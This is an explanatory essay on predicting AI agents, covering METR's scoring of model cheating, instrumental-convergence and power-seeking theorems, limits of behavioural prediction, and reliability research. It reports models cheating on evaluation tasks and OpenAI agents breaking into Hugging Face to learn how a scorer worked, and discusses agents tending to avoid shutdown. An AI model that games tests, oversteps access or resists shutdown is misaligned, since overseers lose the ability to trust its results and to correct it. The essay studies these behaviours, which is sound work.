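The way cheating is scored can greatly change a model's measured success rate. Suppose a model attempts ten long tasks, solves four honestly, cheats on four and fails two. Its success rate is 40 per cent if cheating counts as failure, 67 per cent if we discard those attempts, and 80 per cent if it counts as success. Discarding attempts also loses data, and in METR's case it left no results for several informative long tasks. The upper limit of 11,400 hours is more than five years of full-time work.

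None of the three treatments shows what the model can do without cheating. Counting cheating as failure can underestimate the model, because it might have solved the task properly if it had tried, and counting cheating as success gives it credit for work it never did. METR considers none of the estimates robust. It relied on other benchmark scores and the long-term trend to judge that the model was not significantly beyond the state of the art. It also notes that the wording of prompts and tasks can affect how often a model cheats, as it did in ImpossibleBench.

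OpenAI had the right to review and approve METR's post before publication. METR says that it changed none of its conclusions as a result, but also that readers shouldn't treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight.

In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face during an evaluation. METR reported in August that the agents seemed to be mainly trying to find out how the evaluation's scorer worked.

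## What can be predicted about an agent

Someone who knows an agent's goal can often predict the outcome of its work, even if they can't predict its next action. Predicting its actions takes more evidence, and in a new environment even a complete record of its past behaviour may not be enough.

### Outcomes and actions

Yudkowsky (2008), in *Belief in Intelligence*, imagines Garry Kasparov playing a weaker grandmaster, Mr G. Yudkowsky isn't good enough at chess to predict their moves differently, so for both players he guesses the move that looks best to him. He can still test his belief that Kasparov is the better player, because he expects the game to end in one of the many positions that count as a win for Kasparov. The better he thinks Kasparov is, the more probability he gives to that class of positions. Similarly, the Elo system calculates expected scores from players' ratings, without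 using any moves. A player rated 200 points above an opponent should score about 76 per cent of the available points.

In Yudkowsky's other example, a friend drives him to the airport through a city he doesn't know. He can't predict the turns, but he is confident that they will reach the airport. He needs to know only that his friend wants him to catch the flight (the measure), plans well enough to get there (the optimisation) and knows the city (the world model). If the friend secretly wanted him to miss the flight, good planning and local knowledge would make his prediction less likely to come true.

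Readers of the essay questioned how remarkable this is. One pointed out that we can also predict that a pinball will end up in the hole at the bottom, even though no intelligence guides it. Another replied that we can work out where the ball will go from the probabilities of each bounce, but to predict Kasparov's result we need to know that he is trying to win. Exact probabilities for his move in every position would also be enough in principle, but nobody has them, and knowing his goal makes them unnecessary.

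A third reader compared Kasparov to a thermostat. If we set a thermostat to 20°C, we can predict the temperature of the room but not when the heating will come on, because that depends on the weather and how many people are in the room. A thermostat is a simple reflex agent with no model and no plans. Predicting an outcome therefore requires only an agent that reliably corrects deviations from that outcome. The agent doesn't have to be intelligent or contain the measure.

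A prediction based on an agent's performance measure covers only what the measure counts. We can be sure that a perfect optimiser of M1 (dirty squares sucked clean) will finish the ten-step vacuum world with 5 points. But many plans score 5 points, so we can't say how clean the floor will be. And if we think the agent is maximising M2 (clean squares minus moves) when it is maximising M1, we will wrongly predict a score of 17.

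### Behaviour that most measures favour

We may be able to predict some behaviour without knowing the measure, because it would help under most measures. Steve Omohundro argued in *The Basic AI Drives* (2008) that a sufficiently advanced system with almost any goal would try to improve itself, preserve its utility function, protect itself and acquire resources, unless its designers took steps to prevent this. A machine whose only goal is to win at chess can't win after someone switches it off, and with more computers it can search further ahead. The philosopher Nick Bostrom called the general claim the instrumental convergence thesis. Critics replied that the claim projects human instincts onto machines.

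Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, proved a version of the claim that doesn't depend on instincts. Suppose a robot stands at a junction. If it goes left, someone switches it off for good. If it goes right, it can settle in either of two rooms. The reward at each step depends only on where the robot is, and it maximises its long-run average reward, so only where it ends up matters.

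There are six ways to assign three different rewards, such as 0, 1 and 2, to "off", the first room and the second room. "Off" gets the highest reward in two of them. In the other four, one of the rooms gets it, so going right is best. With 1,000 rooms, going left would be best in only one case out of 1,001.

The general proof uses the same kind of rearrangement. Whenever an assignment of rewards makes "off" the best choice, swapping the rewards of "off" and the first room makes going right the best choice. Each assignment that favours going left has its own partner that favours going right, so those that favour going left can't be in the majority. The second room adds assignments that favour going right and have no such partner.

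Turner and colleagues define the power of a state as the agent's average ability to achieve different goals from there:

POWER(s, γ) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × E[V*(s, γ) − R(s)].

Here V* is the best achievable return from state s, and the average is over possible reward functions. Subtracting R(s) removes the reward for starting in s, which the agent can't control, and the factor in front turns the total into an amount per step. If every state's reward is a random number between 0 and 1, being switched off has a power of 1/2, the average of one such number. A state from which the robot can settle in either room has a power of 2/3, the average of the higher of two such numbers.

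Their theorem for agents that maximise average reward covers much larger environments. It compares sets of long-run patterns, such as staying in one state or moving round a loop. Suppose one set contains a copy of another, and the two share no states with each other or with the remaining patterns that matter. However rewards are assigned to states, ending up in the larger set is then optimal for at least as many rearrangements of those rewards across states as ending up in the smaller one. A switched-off agent stays in one state forever, so if it could instead stay forever in any of at least two other states, most rearrangements make it optimal to avoid shutdown. In Pac-Man, most rearrangements make it optimal to stay alive, though few resemble the game's real score.

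A similar result holds for agents that discount future rewards, but it requires a much closer match between what the agent can do after each action. An agent that cares only about the next reward has no such tendency. In some environments, gaining power is a detour under most rewards. The theorem concerns where the agent ends up, so a robot that tends not to stay in a particular spot may still pass through it.

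Two objections limit what we can predict from this about real agents. The first is that trained policies are rarely optimal. Turner and colleagues accept this, but expect their main conclusions to generalise because researchers aim to bring policies closer to optimal. The second is Turner's later argument that training usually doesn't produce agents that pursue reward. If so, the best policy for the training reward may be a poor guide to what the agent will do.

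The second objection is that designers don't pick rewards at random. "Most" in the theorem means most rearrangements of a reward, counted equally, and Turner and colleagues note that some may be far more likely than others in practice. Under M2, for example, once both squares are clean, they earn 2 points per step whether the robot is on or off, so an agent that maximises M2 has no reason to resist being switched off after step 3. At the start, though, being switched off would reduce its total from 17 to 0. When we know the measure, as here, we should work out its incentives directly, so the theorem is more useful when we don't know it.

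### Decisions in a new environment

We often know what an agent has done in one environment and want to predict what it will do in another. In *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) worked out how far this is possible for an agent that chooses the action with the highest expected utility according to its world model. They represent the world model as a set of variables, each of which depends on other variables and on hidden random factors. They use this representation to describe how the agent behaves, without claiming anything about its internal mechanism.

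These predictions assume that the agent is grounded in the original environment, meaning that it correctly predicts the probabilities of everything that follows each decision it could make there. The observer also knows these probabilities and the utility. This requires data on every decision, so the agent must have explored a little. The observer doesn't know the agent's model of cause and effect, and many models may fit the same data.

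Bellot and colleagues call the agent weakly predictable in a new situation if the observer can rule out at least one decision because another is better in every model that fits. If only one decision remains, the agent is strongly predictable. The preference gap between two decisions is the difference between their expected utilities in the agent's own model.

Suppose a medical AI chooses between treatments 0 and 1. The outcome is 1 if the treatment works and 0 if it doesn't, and a blood pressure indicator, Z, is also either 0 or 1. There are five equally common types of patient, which neither the AI nor the observer can tell apart directly:

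| Patient type | Z | Outcome with treatment 0 | Outcome with treatment 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 4 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Treatment 1 works for 60 per cent of patients and treatment 0 for 40 per cent, so the AI prefers treatment 1. Suppose all the patients start taking a second drug, which sets Z to 1. Types 1 and 4 already had Z = 1, so we know how they respond. They make up 40 per cent of patients, and treatment 1 works for all of them and treatment 0 for half. We don't know what the AI believes about the other 60 per cent, because none of them had Z = 1 in the data.

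| | Successes we know about | Possible successes among the rest | Success rate in the AI's model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treatment 0 | 0.2 | 0 to 0.6 | 0.2 to 0.8 |
| Treatment 1 | 0.4 | 0 to 0.6 | 0.4 to 1.0 |

The preference gap for treatment 1 over treatment 0 can therefore be as low as 0.4 − 0.8 = −0.4, and the gap for treatment 0 over treatment 1 as low as 0.2 − 1.0 = −0.8. Both figures are negative, so we can't rule out either treatment. Bellot and colleagues give two models that fit the table exactly. In one, treatment 1 works for 80 per cent of patients who take the second drug and treatment 0 for 20 per cent. In the other, treatment 1 works for 40 per cent of these patients and treatment 0 for 80 per cent.

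Their Theorem 1 turns this reasoning into a general test. Suppose an intervention sets some variables to z. If the agent sees no further information about the case before it decides, we can rule out decision d* if and only if there is another decision d for which

E_d[Y | z] × P_d(z) − (E_d*[Y | z] × P_d*(z) + 1 − P_d*(z)) > 0.

Y is the utility, on a scale from 0 to 1, and the subscripts show which decision the agent took. The first term is the lowest expected utility that d could have in the agent's model, and the bracket is the highest that d* could have. If the agent also sees a context c, then P(z) becomes P(c, z) wherever it multiplies an expected utility, and the expectations also depend on c. We then divide each side of the comparison by P(c, z) + 1 − P(z), using the probabilities for that side's decision. If the test fails for every pair of decisions, the data fit models in which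 different decisions are best.

The test is easier to pass if the intervention produces something that was already common. Suppose treatment 1 still worked for all patients with Z = 1 and treatment 0 for half of them, but a share q of patients had Z = 1 in the original data. In the AI's model, treatment 1 would then work for at least a share q of all patients, and treatment 0 for at most 1 − q/2. If q were more than two-thirds, we could rule out treatment 0 and, with only two treatments, conclude that the AI would prescribe treatment 1.

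Data from more environments can help. Theorem 2 extends the test to an agent grounded in several environments, such as trials in which experimenters have already set some of the relevant variables. Richens and Everitt proved that an agent that decided optimally under every shift would reveal the whole causal model, but here the observer has seen only a few shifts.

Theorem 3 covers the opposite case, in which the agent learns that the causes of some variable have changed, but not how. No amount of data about its past behaviour can then rule out any decision, and the preference gap between any two decisions could be as low as −1, the lowest possible value. A little information about the change can raise this limit. Suppose the AI moves to a hospital with older patients, where it and the observer know only that 90 per cent have Z = 1. The lower limits for the two treatments are then −0.55 and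 −1.

The limits also loosen if the AI is only approximately grounded. Bellot and colleagues allowed its probabilities to differ from the true ones by a total variation distance of up to 0.1. The smallest gaps they found in random samples of such probabilities were −0.55 and −0.88. Sampling can miss the extremes. If the probabilities for each treatment can shift by the full 0.1 in the worst direction, I get −0.6 and −0.9.

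Finally, the AI may have learned a proxy for the outcome. Suppose that whenever the real outcome is good, the proxy is also good with a probability of at least 0.9. In the AI's model, treatment 1 then scores at least 0.9 × 0.4 = 0.36 on the proxy, but treatment 0 could score as much as 1, so treatment 1's score minus treatment 0's could be as low as −0.64. The reverse difference could be as low as 0.9 × 0.2 − 1 = −0.82.

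| What the observer knows | Lowest gap, treatment 1 over 0 | Lowest gap, treatment 0 over 1 |
|---|---|---|
| The drug sets Z to 1; the AI is grounded and its goal is known | −0.4 | −0.8 |
| The same, but the AI's probabilities may be slightly wrong | −0.55 | −0.88 |
| The same as the first row, but the AI has a correlated proxy goal | −0.64 | −0.82 |
| 90 per cent of the new patients have Z = 1, for unknown reasons | −0.55 | −1 |
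| Something about Z has changed | −1 | −1 |

If we knew nothing about how the proxy related to the real outcome, the third row would also be −1 and −1. This matters for agents with misgeneralised goals, whose behaviour during training fits several goals equally well.

Other assumptions narrow the range, such as knowing that no hidden factor affects both Z and the outcome once we account for some third variable. But some questions about an agent's beliefs stay open however long we watch it. Bellot and colleagues consider whether the AI believes that a patient would have fared equally well as a member of another group, which is one definition of fairness. The AI's behaviour is always consistent with a perfectly fair answer, and the range of possible answers is always one unit wide, so an observer can never conclude that the AI means to be unfair or that it is close to fair.

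### Inferring the goal from conduct

Bellot and colleagues assume that the agent optimises, and that we can observe its utility or something related to it. An observer who sees only the agent's behaviour has a harder problem, because a strange action might reflect a strange goal or a mistake. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, showed that the observer can't tell which from behaviour alone, even if they know the agent's entire policy and prefer simple explanations.

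They split an agent into a reward and a planner, which is a rule that turns any reward into a policy. A perfect planner turns each reward into its best policy, and a biased planner into something worse. For example, several pairs explain the simple reflex vacuum cleaner that keeps moving between two clean squares:

| Planner | Reward |
|---|---|
| Maximises reward perfectly | 1 point for each action that follows its three rules |
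| Minimises reward perfectly | −1 point for each action that follows its three rules |
| Follows the three rules whatever the reward | Any reward, including none |
| Always assumes that the other square is dirty and that plenty of time remains | M2 |

The last explanation is the one the agent's designer would recognise, but it isn't much simpler than the first three. For any pair that fits, we can recover the policy by applying the planner to the reward, so describing the policy takes at most a few more words than describing the pair. Adding a few words to a description of the policy is enough to state any of the first three pairs, so no explanation can be much shorter than those three. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that a sensible account of a person's preferences is probably longer, because it must also describe the person's biases.

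All four explanations predict the same behaviour while the robot's program stays the same, but their predictions differ when someone changes it. If an engineer adds a memory and the robot uses it in its planning, the fourth explanation predicts that the robot will stop once both squares are clean, and the third predicts that it will carry on. To choose between the explanations, we need assumptions about which behaviour counts as a mistake. Inverse reward design makes such an assumption when it treats a designer's reward as a good guide to behaviour in the training environment but not around lava. Developers of artificial agents can also draw on the training history and the code.

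### What the code can tell us

No general method can predict what a program will do, even from its complete code. Rice's theorem, which Henry Gordon Rice published in 1953, concerns properties of what programs compute. If some programs have such a property and others don't, no procedure can correctly decide for every program whether it has the property.

Suppose a checker could decide whether any given program will ever dump dirt. We take an arbitrary program T and write a vacuum program that runs T and then dumps. This program dumps if and only if T finishes, so the checker could tell us whether any given program finishes. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure can do that, so no such checker can exist.

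Alfonseca and colleagues applied this argument to AI in *Superintelligence Cannot Be Contained* (2021). They replaced dumping with harming people and concluded that no algorithm can decide, for every program, whether running it would cause harm. A containment system that relied on such an algorithm therefore could not work for all programs. They also used Rice's theorem to argue that nobody can build a general test for superintelligence in machines.

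That conclusion depends on the word "every". The same argument proves that no algorithm can decide whether an arbitrary program will delete your files, yet engineers can prove that particular programs won't. The model-based vacuum cleaner has only eight starting situations, because it can begin on either square and each square can be clean or dirty. Running it for ten steps from each takes 80 steps in total and confirms that it always ends with a clean floor. A checker can also be useful without deciding every case. One that rejects any program containing the Dump action will reject some programs that would never use that action, but no program it accepts can dump dirt.

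Designers can therefore restrict themselves to programs that they can check. A neural network with a fixed number of layers always finishes computing its next output, so Turing's result doesn't rule out predicting that output. Prediction is still difficult because developers can test only a tiny fraction of the possible inputs. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens (words or parts of words), there are 10⁵⁰⁰⁰ possible prompts of 1,000 tokens. A proof about the program also relies on a model of the environment. The 80-step check assumes that clean squares stay clean, so its result no longer holds if new dirt falls.

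### How consistent language models are

Even if we know a language model's program and input, we may not be able to predict what it will do, because these models usually choose their words partly at random. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) measured how much the behaviour of language-model agents varies when the agents repeat a task. They define an agent's outcome consistency on a task as (2p − 1)², where p is its success rate on that task, and average this over all tasks.

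Suppose one agent always succeeds at half of its tasks and always fails at the rest, while another succeeds half the time at every task. Both are 50 per cent accurate, but the first has a consistency of 1 and the second has a consistency of 0. After a few trials, a user could predict which tasks the first agent would complete, but no number of trials would let the user predict more than the second agent's odds of success.

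Rabanser and colleagues measure the consistency of an agent's actions separately from its outcomes. An agent that always reaches the airport, but by a different route each time, would score well on outcomes and badly on this measure. They consider consistent actions valuable for auditing how an agent works, but less so in open-ended creative tasks. They also measure whether an agent can predict its own failures. If it says it is 80 per cent confident, it should succeed about 80 per cent of the time, and it should be more confident about the tasks it completes than about those it fails.

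One study applied twelve measures of reliability to 15 models on two benchmarks and found that recent gains in capability had brought only small improvements in reliability over 24 months of releases. Its overall score excludes safety violations because an average can hide a rare disaster.

### Systematic and random errors

Inconsistent agents also fail differently from agents that pursue the wrong goal. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, tried to measure which kind of failure is more common by splitting a model's error into two parts:

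error = bias² + variance.

Bias is how far the model's average behaviour is from the target, and variance is how much its behaviour varies between attempts. Error-incoherence is the share of the error that comes from variance. It is 0 if the model makes the same mistake every time, and close to 1 if its mistakes are almost entirely random.

In programming tasks, each test was scored 1 if the model's code passed it and 0 if it didn't, and the error was the squared distance from passing every test. An agent that always fails the same half of its tests has an error-incoherence of 0. An agent with an even chance of passing each test also fails half on average, but bias and variance each contribute 0.25 to its error of 0.5, so its error-incoherence is 0.5.

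Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family, usually with at least 30 attempts at each question. The tasks included science questions, programming problems and questions about AI safety. In all of them, errors became more random as the models reasoned for longer or took more actions. Harder questions take longer, so the researchers also compared attempts at the same question. Errors were more random in attempts longer than the median than in shorter ones, though accuracy was about the same.

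As Qwen3 models grew, their errors became more systematic on easy questions and more random on the hardest ones, though the second trend was noisy. Averaging several answers made errors less random, as statistical theory predicts. An agent that acts in the world can rarely do this, because it often can't undo an action and try again.

One group of researchers concluded that when advanced AI systems fail at complex tasks, the failures are more likely to resemble industrial accidents than the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. Their summary gives the example of an AI that means to run a nuclear power plant but gets distracted by French poetry.

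The conclusion drew several objections. RobertM, in the post *Anthropic’s “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case* (2026), points out that error-incoherence measures only the proportion of errors that are random, so a system that almost never errs can have a very high score. An agent that passes each test 99 times in 100 has an error-incoherence of 0.99, while one that passes once in 100 scores 0.01. The first agent is much better at achieving its goal, and would be more dangerous if the goal were harmful. I don't think this arithmetic explains the result about longer tasks, at least in programming. Longer tasks are usually harder, and a lower pass rate on every test would by itself make error-incoherence fall.

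RobertM also argues that error incoherence stayed the same or fell with model size in most of the experiments. In one exception, Hägele and colleagues trained models to imitate an algorithm that minimises a simple function, and bias fell faster than variance as the models grew. RobertM replies that the smaller models were biased because they lacked ability, so their bias is not evidence about models that pursue the wrong goal. A reply to the post on behalf of Hägele and colleagues agreed that the word "coherence" had caused confusion and that some of the writing had overstated the implications. The later summary uses the term "error incoherence" and describes its relationship with model intelligence as inconsistent.

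The finding about longer reasoning has held up better, but its cause is disputed. The post *another short critique of the anthropic hot mess paper* suggests that a long argument can make more answers look plausible than a short one. The pattern would then come from the questions and appear with any model. Another post, *the hot mess paper conflates three distinct failure modes*, accepts the finding but argues that error-incoherence combines at least three kinds of failure with different causes and remedies.

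The research also dates from the summer of 2025. Every task used to measure bias had a clear target, and Hägele and colleagues believe the measures in their tasks were essentially right, so the experiments provide little evidence about agents with a wrong measure. The researchers worry that for such agents, the difference between the stated and intended measures would increasingly dominate the error as models become more capable. The vacuum cleaner that alternates Suck and Dump is an extreme case. It scores 5 instead of 17 under M2 on every run, so its error-incoherence is 0.
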